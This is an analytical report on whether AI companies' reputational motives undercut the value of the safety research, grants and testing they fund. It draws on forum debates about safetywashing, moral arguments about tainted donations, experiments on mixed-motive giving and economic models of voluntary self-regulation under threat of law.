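# Whether reputation-seeking motives undermine the value of industry-funded safety work

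## What is in dispute when AI developers pay for safety work

Companies that build advanced AI systems also pay for work meant to protect people from those systems. They fund defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, employ researchers who study how to keep AI models under human control, and support outside groups that test the models. This spending may prevent real harm. When it is visible, it also makes a company look responsible to customers, staff and legislators, which makes it easier to keep selling the product that creates the risk. Observers disagree about how much this benefit to the companies should count against the protection, and some think it can cancel the protection entirely.

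The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is the charitable arm of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns 26% of the company. Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) valued that stake at about $180 billion. The foundation plans to give away billions to help the world adapt to AI. Meanwhile, Vox reported, the company was fighting state AI laws. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, so a strict law that lowered the company's value would also leave the foundation with less money for protecting people.

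### Terms and forms of giving

*Industry-funded safety work* means research, tools, services or grants that aim to reduce harm from a product and are paid for by the firms that sell it. A firm has a *reputational motive* when it funds this work in order to look responsible to the public, customers, staff or government. It hopes to gain *legitimacy*, the public and official acceptance that it may go on operating largely as it does. *Societal resilience* is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harms caused by people using AI or by AI systems themselves.

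*Additionality* is the share of a funded result that would not have happened without the funding. If a company gives $10 million to secure hospital software, and the hospitals would otherwise have found $8 million for the same repairs, only a fifth of the result is additional.

Industry funding for safety work takes several forms. A foundation can make cash grants. Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience. A company can make an *in-kind contribution* of product credits, model access or staff time. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* offered policy researchers up to $1 million in credits for its models, alongside $1 million in cash. A company can also employ an in-house safety team, such as the group at Anthropic that studies the inner workings of models. Rival firms can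 also pool their money, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did with several philanthropies in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* of more than $10 million.

Payers keep varying degrees of control over the safety work they fund. Under *arm's-length funding*, the payer cannot choose, direct or suppress the work. In-house teams are about as far from that as possible, and in-house work is a growing part of the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and well-resourced nonprofits. Credits tie the recipient to the donor's own product. Pooled funds can be more independent of the companies that pay into them, but that independence may not last. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, first administered the AI Safety Fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model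 Forum, the companies' own association, took over.

### The case for taking the money

Markets supply too little defence because its benefits are often widely shared. Fixing widely used open-source software protects every user, and a system that detects a new virus early protects everyone who might catch it, but no single beneficiary gains enough to cover the cost. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. Large companies can spend heavily on their own defences, but poorer institutions that society also depends on will struggle to install AI-ready ones in time. Zaremba estimates that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, and that the timescale for AI is years. A modest grant now could therefore be worth more than a large public programme that arrives late.

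Zaremba's history of electrical safety supports private donors less than it might seem to. The protections it describes include a national electrical code and public investment, as well as insulated wires and independent testing laboratories, so it is a case for private money within a system of rules.

Money is also fungible, so a dollar from a software company buys as much of an engineer's time as a dollar from a ministry. Once the engineer has closed a security hole, it stays closed whatever the donor wanted. Even Adam Scholl (2022), who proposed a name for insincere safety work in *Safetywashing*, grants something similar. His example of greenwashing, the practice of making a firm look greener than it is, was the signs that ask hotel guests to reuse their towels. He guessed that the signs' net effect on the environment is mildly positive. Hotels save water as well as laundry costs.

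The argument that motive does not reduce the value of safety work is strongest when an outsider can check the result, such as whether a patch works. Research is harder to judge because much of its value depends on the choice of question, and the funder's interests can influence that choice without biasing any individual finding. Money is also fungible, so a company can relabel spending it would have made anyway to make its product fit to sell, which leaves the total amount of protection unchanged.

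*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, points out that in-house teams have access to unreleased models and computing power that outsiders lack. Their results can also more directly change a product that millions of people use.

### Four claims against it

Critics of industry money tend to run several complaints together. They are worth separating, since each could be true while the others are false.

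One complaint is that the money weakens demand for government measures. If a company is visibly paying for protection, voters and officials may conclude that someone is already dealing with the problem. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) make this charge against OpenAI's programme of up to $2 million, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). They argue that policymakers mistake such gestures for responsible self-regulation and retreat from calls for change. The fall in demand is harmful when it exceeds the fall in risk, since people need less government protection if the work has reduced the danger.

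*Agenda distortion* is a shift in which questions researchers study, or which remedies anyone considers, because of who pays. It can happen without dishonesty. OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* calls for findings that are trustworthy whether or not they favour AI companies, which is a real safeguard. Its criteria also reward work that complements OpenAI's internal research agenda and allow a preference for studies of ChatGPT. OpenAI may therefore influence which questions scientists study even if they are free to report what they find. In the mental health programme, OpenAI (2025) told applicants that a panel of internal researchers and experts would review their proposals.

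Matias and Epps also object that the grants are too small. The mental health grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use its products, which the two researchers consider the most valuable thing it could have given. They expect small studies without those records to be inconclusive and to add to an appearance of scientific doubt. Applications were still open when they wrote, so this was a forecast based on the record of earlier technology companies. They object to the terms and the amount of the funding, and want the industry to pay far more. They propose that AI firms commit 3–5% of their research budgets to independent safety science, a share taken from the Human Genome Project's spending on ethical and social questions.

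The worry about safety research inside the companies is that it drifts towards whatever improves the product. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay advising engineers on whether to join AI companies, claims that these firms strongly select against research that does not serve their main goal of building superintelligence. *What just happened?* (2026), by a former OpenAI researcher, gives the example of a method developed by researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In this method, human raters score a model's answers and the model learns from the scores. OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT, whose launch drew billions of dollars into building stronger AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, doubts that it was very important to ChatGPT.

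A further claim is that voluntary work delays regulation. Voluntary action by firms is said to *pre-empt* a public rule when it makes the rule less likely, weaker or later. This can happen even if public demand for the rule stays high, because legislators may wait to see what a voluntary scheme achieves, or because people who would have campaigned for a law are busy with something else. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, made the second argument in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* (2026) about evaluations, in which outside groups test models for dangerous abilities. The adviser wrote that these tests matter only if a law stops companies from releasing models that fail, and that testing has drawn money and talent away from the effort to pass one. The adviser also argued that testing shifts the burden of proof, because the public has to show that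 a model is dangerous when the company ought to show that it is safe.

Readers of the essay disputed this. One cited the EU's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Texas as existing regulation, and credited evaluators with helping to pass such laws. Another argued that testing groups make a strict law easier to write, because the legislature only has to require what the groups already do. Neither side offered a measurement of how much campaigning the testing groups had displaced.

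*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, whose title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Without regulation, safety measures are optional, so cautious companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless companies skip them and take the lead. This argument assumes that safety measures slow companies down. The complaint about ChatGPT is that a safety method made the product better, in which case reckless companies would want it too. The two objections therefore can't both apply to the same piece of work.

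The last of the four claims is that recipients become dependent on the companies. The ControlAI adviser reports hearing from insiders that they cannot criticise AI companies in public without losing access to the models they test. The head of METR, one of the best-known testing groups, has said that its early work did not amount to meaningful oversight, in part because confidentiality agreements left it with no formal authority to raise an alarm. A group can become dependent without receiving money, because access is itself a contribution that the company can withdraw. Money may soon matter more. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* warns that people at Anthropic will apparently soon fund the oversight organisations that the company once called for.

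Recipients who depend on industry funding can also lose the trust of others. Matias and Epps found in their own research that grieving families who blame technology firms for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take those firms' money. Some academics want such ties at least to be disclosed. According to *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, more than 150 people signed an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to declare links with the AI industry.

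Some recipients stay critical. PICO California, a network of community organisers, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for tighter accountability at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation awarded it $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond those in ordinary charity law, and PICO's director said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) that it would remain active in the coalition. However, a single grant with no promise of renewal tests a group's independence less than relying on the foundation for money every year would.

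### Safety-washing and perceived safety

Much of the AI version of this argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where many AI safety researchers debate. Scholl proposed the word *safetywashing* there in July 2022 and warned that as alignment attracted money and attention, more people would have reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped. A reader who had worked in AI ethics recalled hearing the term often in 2018. In this report, *safety-washing* means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little for safety and much for the firm's image. It is harder to prove than greenwashing because researchers still disagree about which kinds of safety work help, whereas inspectors can measure a factory's emissions.

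Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, extended the charge to sincere researchers doing competent work. The last of Ellen's four reasons was that looking serious about safety helps AI companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and market to consumers.

The argument is that an AI company needs investors and customers to keep paying, skilled people to keep joining and regulators to leave it alone. Few of them can judge the technology for themselves, so they act on perceived safety, an impression they form largely from what others say and write. Actual safety depends on what the technology does to people. In Ellen's view, nobody can invent general safety methods fast enough to keep up with companies that are scaling their models, so in-house research adds little actual safety but a good deal of perceived safety. On this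 view, outsiders then tolerate further scaling, although restricting it would have protected them.

The conclusion has some force if the premise about the research is right, but many researchers reject that premise. Someone who expects today's methods to keep AI systems under control for a few more years, long enough for those systems to help with harder problems, will think the same teams make AI much safer. Some safety work also reflects badly on the company. A team that finds and reports a dangerous ability in a new model gives regulators a reason to intervene.

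Another reply is that research on existential risk, the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, is an expensive way to gain goodwill, because most people find the subject strange and cheaper gestures win more approval. A commenter who works at an AI company made this argument in the discussion of *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. If it is right, a company that pays for such research probably wants the results, and work with more obvious public appeal deserves more suspicion. A second commenter answered that the audience for existential-risk research is small but valuable, since it includes influential people and engineers whom the companies want to hire. Both can be right about different audiences. The first argument weakens as worry about extinction spreads beyond specialists, because the research then impresses more people.

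### What would have happened without the money

These disagreements rest on different guesses about what would have happened without the company's funding, which nobody observes. In the case of the company that pays to secure hospital software, the net benefit of the same engineering work depends on that alternative. If no one else would have paid and no law was in prospect, nearly all of the protection is a gain. But if a legislature was about to require and fund repairs in every hospital, and dropped the bill because the company had stepped forward, the benefit to the repaired hospitals must be weighed against the protection that the law would have given to all of them.

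The forum debate split on the same point. A commenter told Ellen that when a safety researcher turns down a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less worried takes it, and the safety-washing continues a little less effectively. Ellen, answering a similar question from someone else, wrote that treating the choice as one person's decision can be limiting. She argued that if careers advisers and other effective altruism organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community would realise that it may need to restrict the companies' work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at AI companies, was not persuaded and said that such jobs can be the best step for some of its readers.

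Guesses about what would have happened without the safety work are easily biased. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, describes highly motivated reasoning inside AI companies about how much worse things would have gone without the staff's own alignment work. Critics can err in the other direction by imagining a strong law that was never likely to pass. Firmer answers require a real comparison, such as an experiment with a control group or an industry in which some firms volunteered and others did not.

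## Whether a donor's motive matters: moral arguments and experiments on giving

A company's motive for funding safety work could matter in two ways. A selfish motive might make a useful gift worse in itself, so that a researcher does wrong by accepting it. The motive might also help predict what the company will do next, such as which projects it will choose and whether it will still be paying in five years. Someone who rejects the moral objection can still care about the motive because of what it predicts.

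### Is it wrong to take the money?

Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so for them a vaccine bought for publicity is as good as one bought out of kindness. Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) cites General Booth, founder of the Salvation Army, as someone willing to take money from such donors. The philosopher Peter Singer reasoned similarly about the Sackler family, owners of Purdue Pharma, the drug company many people blame for contributing to America's opioid crisis. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving Now*, Singer thinks the Sacklers should spend their billions on reducing suffering rather than on the arts, and that charities would be justified in accepting money for that purpose.

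This answer depends on what the donor would do after a refusal. Barsky, writing for social workers, raises the possibility that the money would go to an even better cause. A university that turns down an AI company's grant does no harm if the company then funds a better laboratory, but it may do a lot of harm if the company spends the money on training a more powerful model.

Critics object that accepting a gift endorses the donor. Ethics Unwrapped quotes the writer Anand Giridharadas, who complained that generosity had long served as "a wingman of injustice". The philosopher Kalynne Pudner (2008) argued that critics must show both that people interpret acceptance as endorsement and that the endorsement does harm, for example by helping a company avoid a law. The objection then becomes an empirical claim about public opinion and regulation. The donor's motive is irrelevant to that claim,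 because a sincere gift can improve a company's reputation just as much as a cynical one.

According to Rahwan and Leuker's *When tainted money should fund public goods*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has proposed that institutions should accept money made through harmful conduct only if the gift is anonymous, so that the donor gains no reputation from it. A donor who wanted only publicity would presumably stop giving. But secrecy also hides any influence the donor has, and it angers people who discover it, as happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology after it took money from the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

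Rahwan and Leuker also asked 2,566 members of the US public and 694 professional fundraisers about invented donors. Some read about a chief executive whose company had no recent convictions, but which some people thought changed society for the better and others had serious concerns about. About 84% of the public and 80% of the fundraisers would accept this person's money, and acceptance was higher when the concern was data privacy. Only 52% of the public and 37% of the fundraisers would accept money from an executive convicted of investment fraud. Anonymity made little difference. Most people therefore seem willing to let institutions take a controversial technology executive's money. However, the largest gift in the study was $100,000, and the fundraisers were warier of large gifts than small ones.

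A more serious charge is that the recipient becomes complicit in the harm. The American abolitionist Frederick Douglass made this charge in Britain in 1846 against the Free Church of Scotland, which had taken money from slaveholders. He said in speeches that the church had "made itself responsible for slavery", and his campaign's slogan was "Send back the money". HistPhil (2021) describes two common replies to such campaigns. One is that refusal may be self-indulgent, because it keeps the recipient's hands clean while people the money could have helped go without. The other is that refusal may be a kind of fetishism, since money itself is neither clean nor dirty.

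Neither reply defeats Douglass's argument, because it was about how gifts affect the people who accept them. According to Political Science Now's *Send Back the Bloodstained Money*, his central claim was that gifts can distort political relationships and subvert political judgement. A church that relies on slaveholders' donations, for instance, may find it harder to condemn slavery. Similarly, an AI testing group may keep quiet for fear of losing access to a company's models. Here too the donor's motive makes little difference, since people may be just as reluctant to criticise a sincere benefactor.

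The recipient's motive may matter more. Unterreiner suggests in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* that a person's duty to give up the benefits of injustice may depend on their intent in acquiring and using them. On this view, a researcher who opposes an AI company's work and uses its money to reduce the danger has a weaker duty to return it. This answers the charge of guilt by association, but good intentions do not protect the researcher's judgement from the influence that worried Douglass.

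Giving Compass describes another way a charity can become complicit, called *moral licensing*: people who have done a good deed feel entitled to do a bad one, so a charity that accepts a gift may help the donor feel free to cause harm elsewhere. If this happens, it is a reason to worry about sincere donors at least as much as cynical ones, because someone who gave purely for publicity has less reason to feel virtuous.

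### How people judge mixed motives

Many people nonetheless object strongly to charity that benefits the giver. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million over nine years for causes such as research on AIDS and breast cancer. When the public learned that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, the criticism was so fierce that the company soon collapsed. By Pallotta's account, donations from one annual fundraiser then fell from $71 million to $11 million.

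*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on this reaction, in which people often rated charitable acts done for personal gain below self-interested acts that involved no charity. In one experiment, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Readers told that she worked at a homeless shelter rated his morality at 4.75 on a nine-point scale, while a separate group told that she worked at a coffee shop rated it at 5.62. Readers who saw both stories rated him about equally moral in each and thought his work at the shelter did more good.

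The reaction can cost a charity money. Another 93 people chose between two promoters for a fundraising drive, one of whom raised more but took a larger cut. Those who imagined running a charity would give up $173,470 on average to avoid hiring the promoter with the larger cut, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation.

Newman and Cain think people compare a self-interested giver with someone who gives selflessly, but do not compare a plainly selfish person with anyone better. To test this, they told 145 people about a shop owner who wanted more business. Readers rated him at 5.70 if he donated millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. Other readers also saw a reminder that the donor could have bought advertising, or that the advertiser could have donated. They rated the donor higher, at 6.53, than the advertiser, at 5.49.

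The evidence that people rate self-interested charity as worse than no charity is modest. The groups were small, and the gap between 5.70 and 6.34 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The last experiment used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. People who read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than people who read nothing about the campaign (5.16 against 5.74), but rated it about as moral (5.93 against 5.86).

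Even a strong effect would show only how people judge donors, not that self-interested charity does less good. The readers who could compare the shelter with the coffee shop thought the opposite, and one reminder reversed the verdict on the shop owner. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, Newman says the effect "can be framed away". Someone deciding whether to take a company's money should compare the gift with what would happen without it, which participants tended not to do until Newman and Cain prompted them.

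Unlike Gap, which did not cause AIDS, an AI company that funds safety work is paying for protection against its own product. It may owe that payment, in which case it can't defend itself so easily by pointing out that it could have given nothing.

### Giving in order to be seen

Newman and Cain suggest one reason why suspicion of mixed motives might be sensible: genuine altruism may be a good predictor of future generosity. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer a model of how the motives interact. A person in their model may give out of concern for the cause, for a material reward, and to look good. In simplified notation, the person chooses a contribution *a* to maximise

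(g + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[α·E(g) − β·E(m)]

Here g is how much the person cares about the cause, m is how much they care about money, y is the material reward for each unit they give, and C(a) is the cost of giving. E(g) and E(m) are observers' best guesses about the person's generosity and greed. α is how much the person values looking generous, β is how much they value not looking greedy, and x is how visible the gift is. If nobody can see the gift, x is zero and so is the reputational part.

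Observers see a gift but not the reasons for it. When giving brings no material reward, a large gift is good evidence of generosity. Once there is a reward, greedy people give too, and observers give each donor less credit. If generosity and greed are unrelated and vary equally across the population, and everyone cares equally about reputation, the weight observers put on a gift as evidence of generosity is 1/(1 + y²), where y is the size of the reward. This weight falls from 1 with no reward to 1/2 when y is 1 and 1/5 when y is 2. A reward can therefore reduce total giving if people lose more in reputation than they gain in money.

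Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment on blood donation that fits this account. Without payment, 52% of women agreed to join a donor programme. When offered about $7, only 30% agreed, but the figure rose to 53% when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no significant effect on men.

Publicity has a similar drawback. Greater visibility makes reputation worth more, so people give more. But if some people care about their image more than others do, observers start to suspect that conspicuous donors are giving for show. In one version of the model, once visibility is high, the extra giving motivated by reputation grows only with the cube root of visibility, so making gifts eight times as visible would double this extra giving.

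An experiment called Click for Charity tested the effects of an audience and of payment together. Economists asked 161 Princeton students to press two keys in turn for up to five minutes, and donated a small sum to charity for each pair of presses. They randomly assigned students either to work privately or to tell the other participants afterwards how much they had raised. Some students also earned as much for themselves as for the charity, and those in the public group had to disclose their own earnings too.

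Unpaid students working for the Red Cross pressed an average of 517 pairs of keys in private and 900 in public. Payment raised the private average to 737 but did not raise the public average, which was 814. An audience made no significant difference to unpaid students working for the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton students disliked, so the Red Cross students were not just showing off how fast they were.

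The wish to look good thus increased unpaid effort for the Red Cross by about 74%, which supports the case for donors who seek reputation. But the students' audience heard exactly how much money each student had raised, so the students could look better only by doing more good. An AI company's audience usually hears about a pledge or a new programme and has no comparable measure of the harm prevented.

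### How a reputational donor would behave

Bénabou and Tirole's model is about people, but it suggests how a company would behave if it gave mainly for reputation and its audience noticed some kinds of giving more than others.

A donor who seeks reputation would favour visible projects over effective ones. Suppose one grant would prevent $3 million of damage by maintaining an obscure piece of software, and another would prevent $1 million and earn a news story. A donor who cares only about results would choose the first, while one who seeks reputation may choose the second. Competition can make this worse. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, average reputation stays fixed, so one donor's gain in esteem is a loss to others. They conclude that competition between sponsors can draw too many people into highly visible activities that bring only moderate public benefit.

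The donor would also take more care over announcements than over delivery. A pledge reaches a large audience when it is announced, but few people check two years later whether the money arrived. Concern for reputation gives a donor a reason to deliver only if someone is likely to expose a broken promise. Public, dated milestones would help by making that exposure easier.

Giving should rise after a scandal, when more people are watching the company and it has more to gain by changing their minds. Observers may discount a gift that arrives a week after bad headlines, which limits how much reputation the company can gain this way. Once attention moves on, the reputational benefit shrinks and the donor cuts back to what it would have given for other reasons. Bénabou and Tirole describe a parallel in Switzerland, where the introduction of postal voting made voting easier but meant neighbours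 could no longer see who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communes it fell.

Sincere donors may do some of these things too. A company might give after a scandal because the scandal alerted it to a danger. Giving that continues when few people notice is better evidence of sincerity, and outsiders can check AI developers' records for it.

### Why measurable work displaces the rest

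Even a company that sincerely cares about safety can neglect important work if outsiders reward only what they can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with proposals to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

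In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, so more time on one makes time for the others harder to spare. The worker shifts attention towards whichever task pays more for an extra hour. If the employer can measure and reward only one task, the worker spends more time on it and less on the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without some care. They prove that the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would make the builder attend only to speed. The model assumes the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and under a fixed fee the builder is willing to divide that work as the owner asks.

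Public approval can act like the bonus. Outsiders can count the dollars a company pledges, the papers it publishes and the tools it releases, but they can't easily tell whether its researchers chose the most important question or whether its managers delayed a product after a worrying test. Praise for the countable work will then draw staff time away from the rest, even if everyone involved wants the product to be safe.

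This conclusion depends on the tasks competing for the same time. If publishing test results also makes a team better at finding flaws, praise for publishing improves both. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when doing it makes the other task easier.

They also propose putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A funder of safety work could set targets for patching software, while giving researchers on open-ended problems steady funding without output targets. Where performance is hard to measure, employers can also restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from a narrow focus on performance pay to a broader view that includes such non-financial instruments. By analogy, if outsiders cannot judge how careful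 a company is, a rule against specific dangerous conduct may work better than praise for its safety research.

### From individuals to companies

These experiments studied individuals making small or imaginary decisions. The Princeton students worked for five minutes to earn the good opinion of a few other students. A company acts through many people, and its researchers may care about safety while its executives care about reputation, so it may have no single motive that predicts its behaviour.

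The differences could make the predictions stronger or weaker for companies. Companies can use a good reputation to win sales and political favour, and they employ people to manage it, which may make them more calculating than students. They also deal for years with the same journalists, officials and employees, who can learn whether the companies kept past promises. A company may also give to prevent a new law. That motive was absent from Click for Charity, and economists have modelled it separately.

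## Economic models of voluntary action under threat of regulation

Economists have studied voluntary action by firms mainly in the context of pollution. In a typical model, a firm's product harms other people, and a regulator or an organised public can impose a costly rule on the firm. The firm can first take a cheaper voluntary measure. Suppose the rule would cost the firm $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing, so the firm expects to lose $60 million. A voluntary measure that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of the rule to 30% would reduce the total expected cost to $50 million, so the firm will take it even if it does not care about the harm.

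Firms also do good to please customers, staff or investors. The political models exclude this by counting only effort beyond what pays for itself in the market. Economists use them to study when a firm will make that extra effort, and whether the public ends up better off than if the firm had done nothing and faced the rule.

### When citizens must pay to organise

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model in which citizens can secure regulation only if they first pay to organise. Firms voluntarily do just enough that organising is not worthwhile for citizens.

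Suppose a campaign for regulation would win citizens protection worth 60 and cost them 25, for a net gain of 35. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth 35, a rule would add only 25, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so citizens do not campaign. They are as well off as if they had, and the firms avoid both a stricter rule and the expense of fighting it.

Citizens can gain when firms invest voluntarily to deter a campaign for regulation. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms deter a campaign by investing so much that citizens would be better off even if they did organise. If organising costs citizens 25, and the investment raises the protection they would have after a campaign from 60 to 64, firms must provide 39 to deter them. Citizens then gain 4, because without the investment they would have organised and netted 35. Both sides can gain because neither spends money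 on a political fight.

Firms provide more when citizens can organise more easily. If a campaign would cost citizens 50, firms need to provide only about 10. If it would cost 70, which is more than the rule is worth to them, citizens pose no threat and firms do nothing. A small voluntary effort may therefore mean that the people at risk are scattered or poor, rather than that the risk is small.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms cut releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose. This supports the claim that firms respond to a political threat, although membership may also rise in places where customers prefer cleaner products. The finding does not show that the public did as well as it would have under a law.

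The favourable result depends on citizens being able to reject a bad bargain. Lyon and Maxwell give this reason in a summary for the magazine Resources: self-regulation that pre-empts a law typically makes society better off because consumer groups can still step in if they find it unsatisfactory. Several things can prevent that:

- Citizens may misjudge what they are getting. If they believe the voluntary protection is worth 35 and it is really worth 10, they stay at home and lose 25. Safety-washing could have this effect.
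- The threat may fade. If supporters drift away and restarting the campaign would cost 45, firms can cut their protection from 35 to 15 without provoking anyone.
- The people who organise may not be the people at risk. A firm can satisfy a national campaign while leaving people abroad, or people not yet born, unprotected.

### Waiting for the firm to act

A regulator may be ready to act without an activist campaign. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled a firm that can regulate itself, activists who can boycott it and a regulator who can impose a rule. They found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

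A simple example shows why the saving comes with a delay. Suppose a product does harm worth 40 a year, and a rule to stop it would cost the regulator 20 to write and enforce. Each month of waiting allows harm of about 3.3, so waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the firm will act that month and save the regulator the 20. The firm has no reason to make that chance any higher than it must to keep the regulator waiting, so it stays at one in six. The wait then lasts six months on average, and the average harm over that time is 20, which cancels the whole saving.

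Egorov and Harstad found that who gains from boycotts and self-regulation depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which leaves activists better off and firms worse off than if nothing had happened. With one, firms regulate themselves to avoid a public rule, which leaves firms better off and activists worse off than they would be under the rule.

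The two economists say this fits with activism and self-regulation being more common in the United States, and public regulation in Europe. The comparison supports the result only loosely, since the United States and Europe differ in many other ways. Still, the result explains how campaigners can reasonably welcome a company's voluntary safety measures in a country with no prospect of a law and oppose the same measures in one about to pass a law.

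### When a lower chance of a law is good for the public

A firm's voluntary action can make a law less likely and still leave the public better off. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator who must put in effort, such as gathering evidence, to get a law through the legislature. The more the firm has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator makes less effort.

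Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a regulator must spend effort valued at 100*p*² to give it a probability *p* of passing. If the firm does nothing, the regulator's best choice is a 50% chance of success. The public can then expect a benefit of 50, less 25 for the regulator's effort, which leaves 25. Now suppose the firm voluntarily provides protection worth 40. A law would add only 60, so the regulator's best choice falls to a 30% chance. The public gets 100 with a probability of 30% and 40 with a probability of 70%, less 9 for effort. This comes to 49, nearly twice as much as before, even though the law is much less likely to pass.

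Fleckinger and Glachant prove that the public always gains from early voluntary action if the regulator wants what is best for society and can only act through a law. The result reverses when the regulator can settle for a voluntary agreement, a target it negotiates with firms. The European Commission made such agreements with European, Japanese and Korean carmakers to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from new cars. A firm that expects to negotiate will act early only if this lowers the target it must accept. It can, because early action weakens the threat of a law, which is the regulator's main source of bargaining power.

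These conclusions depend on the details of the model. In an earlier model by Lyon and Maxwell, the regulator tries to pass a tax first and offers firms a subsidised agreement only if the tax fails. Self-regulation then benefits society even though an agreement may follow. Fleckinger and Glachant also found that self-regulation makes no difference to the public's welfare if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than whether it passes. Someone judging a real company would need to know which situation applies.

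### Promises that nobody can enforce

Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers a regulator whose only response to a broken promise is to ask the legislature for a law, which takes time. The firm keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here B is the protection the firm has promised and C(B) is the cost of providing it. L is the protection a law would require, C(L) is the cost of complying and x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken the law. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and is lower when the firm cares less about future costs.

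If the law and the lobbying would cost a firm 100 and the discount factor δ is 0.8, the firm will keep any promise that costs up to 80. It will also sign a promise that costs 95, because it can break that promise and face the law later, at a cost equivalent to 80 today, whereas refusing to sign would cost it the full 100 immediately. Glachant shows that the firm will sign any agreement, however demanding, so a signature alone is no evidence that it intends to comply.

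The law may also fall short, because lobbying weakens it. In Glachant's model, legislators care partly about campaign contributions from the firm and partly about public welfare, to which they give a weight λ from 0 to 1. If the cost of protection rises with the square of the amount provided, the law requires a fraction λ of the ideal amount. If the regulator also knows δ, the largest promise it can count on the firm to keep is a fraction √(δλ) of the ideal amount. The table shows both fractions when δ is 0.8.

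| Legislators' weight on public welfare (λ) | Protection under the law | Largest promise the firm will keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% of the ideal | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 85% |

A voluntary agreement provides more protection than the law whenever λ is below δ. But the promises a firm will keep shrink as legislators become easier to lobby, because a weaker law is less of a punishment for breaking them. Where λ is 0.2, the agreement provides twice as much protection as the law but still far less than people need. Firms that care less about the future also keep smaller promises. If λ is 0.5 and δ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the largest promise the firm will keep drops from 63% to 45% of the ideal, which is less than the law would provide.

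These promises have value only because of a *regulatory backstop*, a public authority able and willing to impose rules if voluntary action falls short. A firm may also help create the weak rules that make its good deeds look necessary. De Bettignies and Robinson modelled firms with employees who want to correct social problems. Such a firm can profit from letting them do so, and in some settings it therefore lobbies for inefficient rules and then benefits from being a good citizen. Whether society gains or loses overall depends on how costly it is to influence politicians. If this happens in practice, it would be a mistake to judge the good deeds as though the bad rules would have existed anyway.

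### Locking in a weak standard

Voluntary action can also change what a law requires. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modelled two competing firms, one of which sells a better product, and a government that will set a minimum standard. If the firm with the better product can commit to a level of quality before the government decides, the government sets a weaker standard and society is worse off.

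The leading firm benefits from a low minimum standard because a high one would force its rival to improve, which would make the two products more alike and increase the pressure to cut prices. The firm's early commitment to a modest improvement gives the government a reason not to raise the standard very far. The public may still admire the firm because its product exceeds the standard.

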